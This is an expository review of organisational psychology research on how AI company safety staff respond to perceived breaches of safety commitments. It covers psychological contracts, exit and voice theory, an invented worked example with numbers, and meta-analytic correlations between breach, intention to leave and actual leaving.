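# When safety staff believe an AI company has broken its commitments, do they speak up or leave?

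## What a psychological contract is and what safety staff think they were promised

Safety staff are the employees of an artificial intelligence (AI) company who study, test for or reduce the dangers of its models. Many work at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies make safety commitments to the public or to staff. A commitment here is a statement that the company will or will not do something, whether or not a court would enforce it. Safety staff who believe their employer has broken a commitment can object, wait, put in less effort, resign or take the matter outside the company.

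How safety staff respond matters to the public because so few others can check whether a company keeps its commitments. Outsiders can read a developer's safety policy and the report released with a new model, but they can't see how many processors the safety team got last quarter, whether managers cut a test short, or whose objection managers overruled. If the staff who do see these things keep quiet, or leave without explaining why, the public has only the company's own account.

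Organisational psychologists have studied broken promises at work for decades, mostly in jobs far from AI, and their main tool is the idea of a psychological contract. The psychologist Denise Rousseau gave the idea its modern form. QIC-WD's *Psychological Contract Breach*, a research summary from an American centre on the child-welfare workforce, quotes her 1995 definition of it as "individual beliefs, shaped by the organization, regarding terms of an exchange agreement". Because the contract consists of beliefs, it doesn't need a legal document behind it, and an employer may not know that a given term is in it. In an interview, UNSW BusinessThink's *Denise Rousseau on understanding the psychological contract*, Rousseau describes an "anticipatory" contract, which is what people believe they and an organisation will owe each other before they join it. A graduate student who has spent three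 years reading a company's essays on AI risk probably holds several such beliefs before starting work there.

Researchers do not fully agree on what a psychological contract covers. *Psychological Contract Breach and Outcomes* (Topa, Aranda-Carmena and De-Maria, 2022), a review of earlier reviews, reports that most authors tie it to promises the employer and employee exchanged at the start. But while employees answering some questionnaires say whether the employer kept those promises, in others they say whether they find what they received sufficient, which may measure satisfaction as much as promise-keeping.

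*Impact, Interrupted* (Nielsen, Sharma and Goering, 2025) divides the contract into three parts according to what the employee gets. The transactional part covers pay, safe conditions and some short-term guarantee of work. The relational part covers social support and longer-term security, in return for commitment. *Violations of principle* (Thompson and Bunderson, 2003) proposed adding the ideological part, in which the employer owes devotion to a cause. Much of this ideological contract forms without an explicit promise. Recruiters quote the mission statement, managers keep talking about purpose after the recruit has joined, and the employee comes to regard support for the cause as something the employer owes. The ideological rewards listed in *Impact, Interrupted* include support for the cause even when it reduces revenue, which is expensive for a business that earns its money by releasing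 models.

An employer that breaks a promise about pay costs the employee money, but one that breaks a promise about a cause harms someone else. In *Serving the cause when my organization does not*, Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues (2022) give the example of zookeepers who find that management cares only about profit and ignores the animals' well-being. A safety researcher whose employer skips a test is in much the same position, since the people at risk are mostly strangers. Bunderson, in *How work ideologies shape the psychological contracts of professional employees*, argues from a study of doctors that professionals hold their employer to professional as well as administrative obligations, and that their reaction depends on which kind it has neglected.

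### How a promise comes to look broken

A breach is the employee's judgement that the employer has failed to deliver something it owed. *When employees feel betrayed* (Morrison and Robinson, 1997) separates this judgement from violation, the anger and sense of betrayal that often come with it. In this literature, "violation" refers to a feeling, not to breaking the law. An employee whose bonus arrives a month late, and who knows that the payroll system crashed, may see a breach but feel very little. *Pathways through organizational socialization*, which followed new recruits through interviews, describes stronger reactions. Four recruits had been settling in fairly well until their employer broke a promise that mattered to them, and all four began looking for other jobs. One was a trainee health professional whose employer had assured her, when she started, that she could take a holiday at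 a particular time.

*Antecedents of Psychological Contract Breach* (Vantilborgh, Bidee and colleagues, 2016) summarises the two sources of breach that Morrison and Robinson identify. The first is reneging, in which the employer recognises an obligation but is unable or unwilling to meet it. The second is incongruence, in which the two sides understood the obligation differently all along. Suppose a manager tells a new researcher, "You'll have the computing power you need." The company is unable to deliver if the data centre opens late, and unwilling if executives give the processors to a product team instead. If the manager meant enough for this year's experiments but the researcher understood it as an ongoing claim on a growing budget, each may sincerely believe the other is being unreasonable.

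How angry employees get about a breach depends partly on why they think it happened. Robinson and Morrison (2000), in *The development of psychological contract breach and violation*, surveyed 147 managers just before they started new jobs and again 18 months later. Managers felt more violated by a breach when they both believed the employer had deliberately reneged and felt it had treated them unfairly in the process. Breach was more common among people who had had little contact with the organisation before joining and no formal induction, as one would expect if many breaches stem from misunderstanding. It was also more common among those who had many other job options when they were hired, as many AI researchers do.

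In Morrison and Robinson's account, employees compare what they received with what the employer owed them, and notice a breach only when the gap passes some threshold. A team that expected 100 processors and got 95 may never think about it. Other theorists, whom Vantilborgh and colleagues also discuss, emphasise comparisons with past experience, colleagues, or something in the surroundings, such as the organisation's mission statement. In two studies, one of which used 289 daily surveys from 42 volunteers at a Belgian youth organisation, Vantilborgh and colleagues found that mood also affects reports of breach. Across both studies, people with more resources in their work, such as a say over their tasks, felt better and so reported fewer breaches. Bad mood raised reports of breach only in the short term. A report of breach is therefore evidence about the employer, but the employee's recent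 mood also affects it.

A published policy can count as a promise to each employee. In *Breaking the silence*, a 2026 study of mistreatment at work, an employee describes the company's policies on respect and harassment as "just words on paper" because abusive supervisors kept their jobs. The study treats the company's failure to follow its policies as a breach, though they were addressed to the whole workforce and nobody had negotiated them with that employee.

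### Leaving, speaking up, waiting and slackening

The vocabulary for what employees do next comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, turned it into a scheme of four responses to dissatisfaction at work. For example, a manager might promise a shop assistant every second weekend off and then put her down for five weekends running. Taking a job at another shop would be exit, and asking the manager to fix the rota would be voice. Working the weekends without complaint, trusting that things will improve after Christmas, would be loyalty, which in this scheme means only hopeful waiting. Turning up late and leaving the shelves half empty would be neglect.

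Rusbult and colleagues class exit and voice as active responses, and loyalty and neglect as passive ones. They call voice and loyalty constructive, and exit and neglect destructive, but only in terms of the relationship between employee and employer. A resignation that alerted a government to a real danger would still count as destructive, because it ends the employment. Their definition of exit also includes job-hunting and thinking about quitting. It is safer to distinguish turnover intention, which means planning to leave, from actual turnover, which counts only people who have left.

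Silence means holding back a concern that one could have raised. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, pairs it with upward voice, which means voluntarily passing concerns, suggestions or bad news to someone higher up. Silence is common. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time business degrees, and 34 of them (85%) recalled at least one matter that they thought important but felt unable to raise with their bosses. They most often said they feared that others would see or label them negatively. The sample is small and self-selected, so the percentage is not an estimate for workers in general. A silent employee may be waiting loyally, putting in less effort or quietly applying elsewhere, so silence is not a fifth category separate from the other four. One man in the study had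 raised a concern, heard that he was becoming a troublemaker, and then withdrew into what he called "a detached mode". He had moved from voice to silence, and perhaps partly to neglect, without changing jobs.

Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, through an internal channel, to an authority or in public. It differs from ordinary voice because it alleges wrongdoing. A researcher who tells her manager that a test is too weak is using ordinary voice, but she is blowing the whistle if she tells the board that the manager falsified the result. Rusbult and colleagues count whistleblowing as voice. Morrison (2022), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, excludes whistleblowing to outsiders and uses "voice" only for informal upward communication. Studies that follow her usage cover how employees talk to their bosses, so they provide little evidence about who will go to a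 regulator.

Some responses combine exit and voice. An employee who threatens to resign unless the company puts things right is using the prospect of exit as a form of voice. *Actively Coping with Violation* (Schalk, De Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) examined 31 Dutch cases, 23 from supervisors at a car-leasing company and eight from court rulings. Such threats mostly contributed to damaging or ending the employment relationship, though a few helped to repair it. In a public departure, the employee leaves and publicly explains why. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* allows for such combinations. A public departure need not be whistleblowing, because a person can explain that they disagreed with the company's priorities without accusing anyone of misconduct. A researcher who resigns with a warm farewell message and no reasons has used exit alone, even if they explain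 their reasons privately to friends.

### What a safety researcher may be relying on

Five kinds of promise matter most to safety staff, and they differ a good deal in how firm they are.

| What the researcher counts on | Where it usually stands | Who makes it | Whether the company may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing resources | A budget or a manager's word; occasionally a public announcement | Executives or the team's manager | Budgets change routinely; a named amount for a named period leaves little room |
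| A say in releases | An internal review procedure, or a conversation at hiring | Executives or hiring managers | Yes; executives usually keep the final decision |
| Freedom to publish | Internal review rules, or a recruiter's assurance | Research managers or recruiters | Usually, and signed confidentiality terms may limit it from the start |
| A written safety policy | A public document | The company, often with board approval | Usually, by a procedure in the policy itself |
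| A stated mission | A public charter, sometimes the company's legal documents | Founders and the board | Legal wording is harder to change, but its meaning stays open to argument |

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a new team working on the control of highly capable AI, over four years. The pledge covered a fifth of what OpenAI had at that date, but a hopeful recruit could have understood it as a fifth of everything the company would ever own. The announcement also gave no timetable for handing over the computing power within the four years. Staff and the company could therefore easily understand the promise differently (incongruence), whether or not OpenAI delivered.

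Other documents also limit what they promise. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, so a researcher who joined later expecting to publish openly had some warning. Under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal safety group made recommendations, but leadership made the decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which governs how it handles catastrophic risks from its models, allows for amendments, and Anthropic has revised it several times since 2023.

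An employee's psychological contract need not follow any of these distinctions. A researcher may give more weight to a hiring manager's remark over lunch than to a policy the board approved, even if the manager had no authority to commit the company to anything.

### Broken, changed or disputed

Breach is the employee's judgement, so it cannot by itself establish what the company did. That requires checking the record separately to see whether the company broke a promise, openly changed a policy, or disagreed with the employee about a risk it had not promised to do more about.

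Imagine that Ines, a researcher at a developer called Larkfield, tests whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. Larkfield's published policy commits it to three weeks of this testing before every release. In the first version of the story, Larkfield breaks that promise when its executives release a model after six days. The policy on its website stays the same, and nobody mentions that the testing was cut short.

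In the second version, Larkfield publishes a new policy in March that replaces the three weeks of testing with whatever period the head of testing thinks necessary, and it explains the change to staff. In May it releases a model after six days of tests. Ines may think this reckless and feel as betrayed as in the first version, particularly if the three weeks were the reason she took the job. A questionnaire would record a breach in both cases, but in this one Larkfield changed its policy openly and then followed the new one.

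In the third version, the policy stays as it was and the tests run for the full three weeks. Ines thinks the results show that the model would give a novice real help. The executives conclude that it adds little to what a library already offers, and they release it. Ines could be right, and the consequences of ignoring her could be worse than in either of the other versions. Still, Larkfield did what it had said it would do, and she and the executives disagree only about the risk.

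Real cases are harder to classify, mostly because of dates and wording. A company that rewrites its policy after the release, or without telling the people who relied on it, has broken the promise that was in force at the time. If the original policy included a pledge never to weaken the rule, weakening it openly also breaks that pledge. Mission statements are the hardest to classify. A researcher who says the company has abandoned its mission may be describing a real ideological breach, but unless the mission includes a specific commitment that the company failed to meet, an outsider can usually confirm only that the two sides disagree about what the mission requires.

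## What the theories predict about speaking up and leaving

In every version of the Larkfield story, Ines has to decide what to do next. Social scientists have several theories about how people in her position choose, most of them developed with customers, students or ordinary office workers in mind. The theories differ on whether the people who care most about a problem will stay and argue or be the first to leave.

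### Easy exits and lost complaints

Hirschman started with customers. Economists of his day mostly assumed that a buyer who disliked a product would either switch to another firm or put up with it. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later account of his framework, gives the example of people who think carmakers are selling dangerous vehicles. They can buy elsewhere, but they can also join together to press management for safer ones.

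Hirschman assumed that an organisation in decline can learn of it either because people leave ("exit") or because they complain ("voice"). He also assumed that leaving is usually easier, since it only requires somewhere to go, while complaining takes effort and achieves nothing unless somebody listens. His third assumption was that people differ in how much they mind a drop in quality. He predicted that when leaving was easy, people would often do it instead of complaining, and that the first to leave would often be those whose complaints would have done the most good. When a state school gets worse, for instance, the parents who care most about education may move their children to private schools, and the head teacher then hears less from the parents who would have pushed for improvement.

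The same could happen to a safety team. Suppose five of Larkfield's twenty testers are much more troubled than the rest by the shortened test, and all five resign. The next time executives cut a test short, they may face fewer objections because the testers most likely to object have left.

In Hirschman's theory, attachment to the organisation makes people slower to leave, which gives speaking up time to work. He called this attachment loyalty, and his loyal member may complain a great deal, whereas Rusbult and colleagues later used the word for waiting patiently. Attachment helps most when the person could still leave, because a threat to go has little effect when it comes from someone with nowhere else to go.

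Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, turned part of this theory into a formal model of firms and their customers, in which voice is more likely in concentrated markets, where customers have few other firms to choose from. They tested the model on tweets to major American airlines and found that people tweeted more when quality fell. The finding applies only loosely to employees, because criticising one's boss can have serious consequences, while a rude tweet to an airline has almost none for the customer.

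Hirschman also described people who stay too long. He was writing during the Vietnam War, which a number of American officials privately opposed, though hardly any resigned in protest. Unlike a driver who escapes a car's faults by switching to another make, an official who resigns over a war still lives in a country that is fighting it. That is a real reason to stay and try to change the policy, but Hirschman thought officials were apt to exaggerate it. They could tell themselves that they were preventing something worse, and the worse the policy became, the more necessary their presence seemed. This reasoning also let them keep their jobs. Meanwhile, their colleagues came to expect their objections, listened politely and discounted them. Hirschman argued that for someone who will still care about the outcome after leaving, the real alternative to speaking up inside is speaking up outside.

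Resigning from an AI company doesn't protect a safety researcher from a dangerous model that the company releases. Hirschman's theory therefore predicts that safety staff's high standards and good job prospects should make them leave early, but that their concern about what the company does next should make them reluctant to leave at all.

### Satisfaction, alternatives and investment

Rusbult and colleagues tried to predict which of the four responses (exit, voice, loyalty or neglect) a dissatisfied employee will choose. They assumed that employees react sensibly and weigh the consequences, and that the choice depends on three things. The first is how satisfied the employee was before the problem arose. The second is the quality of the alternatives, which include other jobs, early retirement and not working at all. The third is investment, meaning whatever the employee has put into the job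 and would lose by leaving, such as years of service, training that is no use elsewhere, friends at work and unvested retirement funds.

Employees who were satisfied with the job should be more inclined towards voice and loyalty, because they have good conditions to restore. Good alternatives should encourage the two active responses, exit and voice, because they give employees somewhere to go and some bargaining power. Employees who have invested a lot in the job should also favour voice and loyalty, because they have a lot to lose by leaving. The theory makes twelve predictions, one for the effect of each of these three conditions on each of the four responses. Farrell and Rusbult (1992) pooled five studies in *Exploring the exit, voice, loyalty, and neglect typology* and found good support for ten of them.

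| When this is higher | Exit | Voice | Loyalty | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the problem | Less | More | More | Less |
| Quality of alternatives | More | More | Less (not well supported) | Less |
| Investment in the job | Less (not well supported) | More | More | Less |

One of the two weak predictions is that investment keeps people from leaving, which is why companies pay staff in shares that vest slowly. The evidence is mixed. Rusbult and colleagues pooled three studies in 1988 and found that investment reduced exit. Rusbult and Lowery's *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues* found the same in a 1979 survey of American federal employees. In the pooled studies, investment also went with more voice and less neglect.

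Individual studies also qualify the prediction about alternatives. In one experiment, Rusbult and colleagues asked 128 students to imagine working for a supervisor who had begun to give arbitrary instructions, and varied how good their other job offer was. The students' average tendency towards exit, on a nine-point scale, rose from 2.44 when the offer was poor to 5.65 when it was good. Their tendency towards voice also rose, but only from 6.21 to 6.75.

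In a second experiment, 80 students worked through three sessions in a mock newsroom while the task got harder and the supervisor's comments got nastier. At the end, each student picked one of four memos to send him. Of the 40 who could move to a well-paid alternative task, 16 asked to transfer and 11 suggested changes. Of the 40 whose alternative paid badly, 8 asked to transfer and 12 suggested changes. Good alternatives doubled the requests to leave but made little difference to how many students suggested changes, which seems to fit Hirschman's prediction better than Rusbult's. The numbers are small, and the students had only a few dollars at stake.

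Only one of the three studies in the 1988 paper surveyed real employees, 473 union members at a communications company. Satisfaction, alternatives and investment together explained about a third of the variation in their tendency towards exit, but only about 8% in voice. The model is therefore much better at predicting who thinks about leaving than who will speak up. None of the studies observed anyone quitting or filing a complaint.

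For safety staff, the investment that matters most is probably unvested equity, company shares or options that an employee loses by leaving before a set date. It resembles the unvested retirement funds on Rusbult's list. But the experiments varied time in the job and specialised training, and people who have spent two years in a job may feel differently about it from people waiting for a payment. Rusbult and colleagues left open whether "golden handcuffs", pay arrangements meant to discourage leaving, also discourage neglect, so equity could keep researchers in their jobs even after they have stopped trying.

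### When the promise was about a cause

Most theories of psychological contracts assume that when an employer gives less than it owed, the employee gives less in return. Thompson and Bunderson argued that this reasoning fails when the employer has broken an ideological contract, because other people bear the loss. Ines can make up for a late bonus from Larkfield by working less, but if she responds to cuts in safety testing the same way, even less testing gets done.

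They also assumed that people who work for a cause build part of their self-image on it, so a breach threatens their sense of who they are. They therefore predicted principled dissent. Employees, they wrote in a passage quoted by Deng and colleagues, may try to "rectify the violation on moral grounds". This can mean staying with an employer they no longer trust because the cause still needs defending there.

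But people can defend a cause without speaking up. Deng and colleagues, who tested a version of the idea on hospital staff, expected people to respond by doing more for those the cause is meant to help and by improving their own professional skills. A doctor could do both without telling the hospital's managers that they had let patients down. Ines might likewise spend her evenings running the tests that Larkfield skipped and never raise the matter with an executive.

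It is also unclear whether strong professional values keep people from leaving. In earlier research, people who identified strongly with their profession tended to distance themselves from an employer that had violated their contract. Deng and colleagues, who cite this research, expected the reverse when the breach concerned the cause itself. But the prediction that people stay assumes they believe they can still do some good from inside. A researcher who decides that her employer has become the main danger could leave because she is devoted to the cause.

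### After the anger

The theories so far treat the response as one decision. *The psychological contracts of violation victims* (Tomprou, Rousseau and Hansen, 2015) proposes a model of what happens after a violation to employees who feel betrayed but stay with the employer. Its premise is that they try to cope with what happened, and that how they cope helps determine what kind of psychological contract they end up with.

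Schalk and colleagues describe four possible results. Under "thriving", the new contract is better than the old one, for example if Larkfield restored the three weeks of testing and also let the head of testing delay a release. Under "reactivation", the old terms return. Under "impairment", the new contract is worse than the old one, perhaps because Ines now assumes that any test may be cut short. Under "dissolution", the worst result, she still works there but remains in a chronic state of violation. These four cover only people who stay, so Schalk and colleagues added the "deserted" contract, which an employee abandons by leaving.

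Tomprou and colleagues predicted that tackling the problem directly, by speaking up or getting help, would make repair more likely. Schalk and colleagues thought this depended on how people speak up. An employee can bring evidence, propose a solution, go over the manager's head or threaten to resign, and can repeat any of these. Earlier research on workplace dissent suggests that people usually begin with evidence and proposals, and turn to more threatening methods after these have failed several times. Ines might first show her manager what the shortened test could have missed, then suggest a faster test, then write to the chief executive, and only then threaten to resign.

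If that pattern is common, resignation threats will often end badly partly because people make them in disputes that were already going badly. The 31 Dutch cases can't show how much of the outcome was due to the threat and how much to the months before it. Also, not everyone escalates one step at a time. Rusbult and colleagues reviewed research on a similar idea, that unhappy workers progress from absence to quitting, and found weak and inconsistent support for it.

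### An invented example with numbers

A calculation with invented numbers helps show how these pressures interact. In the first version of the Larkfield story, executives intend to release the model after six days of testing. Ines can stay silent, speak up or leave, with silence scored as zero.

Speaking up is worth *pB* − *c*, where *p* is the chance that it changes the decision, *B* is how much she values changing it, and *c* is the effort, lost standing and risk involved. Leaving quietly is worth *G* − *F*, where *G* is her gain from another job and *F* is the equity she forfeits. The value of leaving does not include *B* because a quiet resignation does not change the decision, as with Hirschman's officials. Suppose *B* is 100, *c* is 20, *G* is 15 and *F* is 30.

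If she has a 30% chance of changing the decision, speaking up is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 and leaving is worth 15 − 30 = −15, so she speaks up. At a 10% chance, speaking up is worth 10 − 20 = −10. Speaking up and leaving are then both worse than silence, so she stays and says nothing. In both cases she stays at Larkfield because of her equity, but she speaks up only if her chance of changing the decision is above *c*/*B*, or 20%. Someone who looked only at Larkfield's low turnover could not tell whether its safety staff were speaking up or staying silent.

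After her shares vest, *F* is zero and leaving is worth 15. That beats speaking up at either chance of success, so she leaves.

But she could speak up first and leave only if that fails. If her shares have vested and speaking up has a 30% chance of working, this plan is worth 20.5 to her (a 30% chance of 100 plus a 70% chance of 15, minus 20 for speaking up), which is more than she gets by leaving quietly at once. Rusbult's prediction that good alternatives encourage voice makes sense here, because the other job makes failure less harmful to her. If the chance is 10%, the plan is worth only 3.5, and she does better to leave quietly, as Hirschman feared.

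A public departure combines the payoffs of speaking up and leaving. If speaking from outside has the same cost and chance of success as speaking from inside, a public departure is worth *pB* − *c* + *G* − *F*.

| Option | Before vesting, 30% chance | Before vesting, 10% chance | After vesting, 30% chance | After vesting, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speak up and stay | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
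| Leave quietly | −15 | −15 | 15 | 15 |
| Leave publicly | −5 | −25 | 25 | 5 |
| Best of the four | Speak up | Stay silent | Leave publicly | Leave quietly |

In practice, leaving would change both her chance of success and what she would lose by speaking up. Reporters and politicians might put more pressure on Larkfield than she could, or the executives might find her easier to ignore once she had stopped coming to meetings. She could also lose more by speaking publicly, particularly if she had signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term forbidding her to criticise the company. If that raised her loss from 20 to 40, a public departure after vesting would be worth 5 at a 30% chance of success, and she would leave quietly instead.

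### Where the theories conflict for safety staff

Many safety staff at frontier developers have good job alternatives, large equity holdings and a strong commitment to a cause. The theories conflict on whether each of these makes staff more likely to speak up or to leave.

Hirschman's theory and Rusbult's both predict that staff with good job alternatives are more likely to leave, but only Rusbult's predicts that they are also more likely to speak up. The order of events would help to distinguish the two. If researchers usually object, fail to change the company's course and then resign, their job prospects have probably made them more willing to speak up, as Rusbult's theory predicts. Leaving without objecting would fit Hirschman's theory better, and the company would lose their criticism as well as their work. Rusbult's experiments found that alternatives had a much larger effect on leaving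 than on speaking up, so it would be unwise to count on staff objecting before they resign.

Equity should make people speak up if it works like the investments that Rusbult and colleagues studied. But it can also make speaking up riskier, because an employee dismissed for objecting may lose her unvested shares as well as her job. If Ines were dismissed before vesting, she would forfeit 30 and gain 15 from her next job, a net loss of 15. If objecting carried a two-in-three chance of dismissal, the expected loss of 10 would cancel the whole benefit of speaking up at a 30% chance of success. Rusbult and colleagues asked about investments that people lose by leaving, and did not test what happens when the employer can take them away.

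The disagreement about devotion to the cause is harder to settle. Caring more about the outcome raises *B*. If *B* were 250, Ines would speak up before vesting even at a 10% chance, which fits Thompson and Bunderson's prediction of principled dissent. But strong convictions could also raise *G*, because she would place more value on a job at a company that tests its models properly. If *G* rose to 45 while *B* stayed at 100, leaving before vesting would be worth 15, and she would leave rather than speak up and stay, even at a 30% chance. Devotion to safety could therefore produce either the most persistent internal critics or the earliest leavers, depending on whether a researcher thinks she can do more good at Larkfield or elsewhere.

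That judgement may depend partly on what the company did, because Ines's chance of winning the argument could be very different after a broken promise than after an open change of policy. While the three-week rule is still on Larkfield's website, she can point to it and ask the executives to keep their word. If they have openly replaced it, or have followed it but read the test results differently, she has to persuade them that their judgement is wrong. If she expects to fail, she has less reason to speak up, even though she may be just as angry.

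## Surveys: breach, intention to leave, actual leaving and speaking up

Ines is fictional, and Rusbult's experiments used students. Most of the evidence about real employees comes from questionnaires. Researchers ask people how well their employer has kept its promises and whether they plan to leave, then calculate the correlation between the answers. A correlation of 0 means one answer doesn't help predict the other, a correlation of 1 means it predicts the other perfectly, and a negative correlation means one tends to fall as the other rises.

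Individual surveys disagree widely about how strongly breach is related to intention to leave. *The Impact of Economic Factors on the Relationships Between Psychological Contract Breach* (Jayaweera, Bal and colleagues) lists 61 samples in which researchers measured both, and the correlations range from below zero to 0.75. A meta-analysis averages results like these, usually giving large samples more weight.

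### Planning to leave and leaving

*The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes* (Zhao, Wayne and colleagues, 2007) pooled the research on eight outcomes. People who reported more breach felt more betrayed and mistrustful, were less satisfied and committed, did their jobs less well, did less voluntary extra work and were more likely to plan to leave. But the analysis found no reliable relationship between breach and actually leaving.

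Jayaweera and colleagues later repeated the exercise with research published up to 2018. *Moderating effects of national culture on the psychological contract breach and outcome relationship* (2021), a companion paper on the same data, lists 134 studies, but it counts a survey once for each outcome measured. Of these, 61 concern intention to leave and only six concern actual leaving.

| Outcome and source | Samples | People | Average correlation with breach | After correction | 95% interval |
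|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention, Zhao and colleagues | 22 | 6,268 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.49 |
| Intention, Jayaweera and colleagues | 61 | 20,753 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.29 to 0.39 |
| Actual leaving, Zhao and colleagues | 5 | 730 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.12 to 0.23 |
| Actual leaving, Jayaweera and colleagues | 6 | 6,869 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.12 |

The correction raises each figure to allow for imprecise questionnaires, which blur real relationships.

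Something is wrong with the last row, because both estimates lie outside their own interval. The paper's appendix suggests why. One of the six samples has 6,001 people, about 87% of the total, and a correlation of 0.09. The other five are small, with correlations from −0.02 to 0.32. The unweighted average of the six correlations is 0.135, close to the published figure, while the average weighted by sample size is 0.10, which falls inside the interval. The weighted average is probably the better estimate.

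Either way, the newer work revises the 2007 result less than it seems to. Zhao and colleagues had only 730 people, and their interval already included 0.10, so they ​did not detect a relationship but did not rule one out. The newer data suggest a weak relationship, but Jayaweera and colleagues calculate that two more studies could be enough to overturn it, and they advise caution.

A later doctoral dissertation pooled far more research, 467 studies with 517 samples. Like Zhao and colleagues, it found that breach affects people mainly through their feelings. Their judgment of what each side owes the other seems to matter less. The dissertation also pooled studies that measured breach and its correlates at different times. These estimates help to establish which came first, since people who already want to leave may start noticing broken promises.

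The older meta-analyses also have faults. Topa and colleagues marked eight reviews of this literature against an 11-point checklist, and the seven meta-analyses among them scored between 4.5 and 6.5. Most often, the reviewers had not assessed the quality of the surveys they pooled. None declared conflicts of interest, although in four cases they pooled some of their own earlier surveys. Topa also co-wrote at least two of the eight reviews. Topa and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, but the averages follow a pattern.

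| Outcome | Average correlations with breach across the reviews |
|---|---|
| Trust in the organisation | −0.53 to −0.36 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.45 to −0.38 |
| Commitment to the organisation | −0.38 to −0.32 |
| Intention to leave | 0.30 to 0.36 |
| Neglect | 0.21 |
| Voluntary extras | −0.31 to −0.11 |
| Performance of the job itself | −0.20 to −0.07 |
| Actual leaving | 0.05 to 0.13 |

Breach has its strongest relationships with what people think and feel about the employer, and weaker ones with what they do.

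### What the correlations mean for 100 people

Suppose a company has 100 employees, divided into the 50 who report more breach and the 50 who report less. Suppose 20 of the 100 plan to leave and 20, not necessarily the same people, do leave over some period. If breach made no difference, each group would include ten people who plan to leave and ten who do leave.

| | Correlation | In the high-breach group | In the low-breach group |
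|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to leave | 0.32 | 14 | 6 |
| Leave, using the 2007 estimate | 0.05 | 11 | 9 |
| Leave, using the newer estimate | 0.10 or 0.13 | 12 | 8 |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that scores for breach and intention follow a bell curve, that the 20 people with the highest intention scores are the ones planning to leave, and that the company is typical of those in the surveys. The choice of 20 is arbitrary but does not matter much. If ten people were planning to leave instead, the newer estimate would put about six in the high-breach group and four in the other.

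On the newer estimate, 38 of the 50 people who reported more breach stay at the company. Eight of the 20 leavers come from the group that reported less breach, and presumably left for other reasons. The 2007 interval is wide. Converted in the same way, it allows for between 8 and 14 of the leavers to come from the high-breach group.

The table also shows that the raw correlations exaggerate the difference between intending to leave and leaving. Intention varies by degree, but leaving is a yes-or-no outcome, which limits how high a correlation can go. When 20 people in 100 leave, the correlation of 0.10 for leaving is equivalent to about 0.14 on a continuous scale, which is still less than half the 0.32 for intention.

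### Why plans and departures differ

Four of the six samples in the studies of leaving also measured intention to leave, and in all four, breach was more strongly related to intention than to leaving. Among the 283 doctors in Bunderson's study, for example, the correlation was 0.34 for intention and 0.18 for leaving. The difference therefore doesn't arise simply because the studies of leaving covered more patient people.

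Topa and colleagues suggest that leaving depends on circumstances that have little to do with the breach, such as whether the person has another job to go to and can afford to move. They also suggest that breach affects behaviour through intention, so the relationship would weaken at each step. If breach affected leaving only by making people want to leave, its correlation with leaving would equal its correlation with intention multiplied by the correlation between intention and leaving. Breach has a correlation of 0.32 with intention and 0.10 with leaving, so the correlation between intention and leaving would have to be about 0.3. A breach could therefore provoke a strong reaction but have little effect on departures, if many people who plan to leave never do.

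The way researchers collect the data probably widens the difference. In most surveys the same person reports both the breach and the intention to leave, often in one sitting, so someone having a bad week may answer both questions more negatively. Vantilborgh and colleagues found that bad mood raised reports of breach in the short term. Mood on the day of the survey should have much less effect on the correlation between reported breach and resignation months later.

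Jayaweera and colleagues found that breach was more strongly linked to intention to leave where unemployment was high. They had expected the opposite, because people with few alternatives should put up with more. Their explanation is that employees in a weak job market keep working well to protect the job they have, while looking harder for another. If so, staff may be most eager to leave when other jobs are hardest to find, and surveys of intentions would predict resignations poorly.

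If a third of an AI company's safety team said in a poll that they were thinking of leaving after a broken commitment, that would be good evidence of bad morale, but it would not mean that a third of the team was about to leave. A year without resignations also would not show that the team had accepted what happened.

### Speaking up

Fewer surveys cover speaking up. It is not a main outcome in the reviews that Topa and colleagues assessed, so there is no pooled figure to compare with those for leaving.

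Turnley and Feldman (1999), in *The Impact of Psychological Contract Violations on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, surveyed more than 800 managers about all four responses in Rusbult's scheme. Managers who reported more breach also reported more exit, voice and neglect, and less loyalty. Jayaweera and colleagues list the correlation between breach and exit as 0.38, counting exit as intention to leave. For a related paper, Turnley and Feldman (2000), *Re-examining the effects of psychological contract violations*, they list correlations of 0.48 with intention to quit and −0.46 with performance of job duties. The performance figure suggests a much stronger link between breach and neglect than the average of 0.21 in the reviews.

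The 1999 survey also bears on the disagreement between Hirschman and Rusbult about job alternatives. The managers' circumstances, including whether they had attractive jobs to go to, affected how strongly breach was related to exit, but not how strongly it was related to voice, loyalty or neglect. This doesn't support Rusbult's prediction that people with good alternatives will speak up more, and fits better with the results of her own experiments on students. After a breach, safety researchers whom other companies would gladly hire may be more likely than others to resign, but no more likely to object first.

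Other surveys seem to contradict the finding on voice. In *How Does Strategic Human Resource Management Impact on Employee Voice Behavior*, Li, Zhang and Yan (2022) studied 553 employees. Those with a stronger psychological contract reported more innovation, but the strength of the contract had no reliable relationship with voice. Indirect evidence also suggests that breach reduces voice. Researchers often class helpful suggestions with the voluntary extras that people do for an employer, and in every review that covers these extras, people who report more breach do fewer of them.

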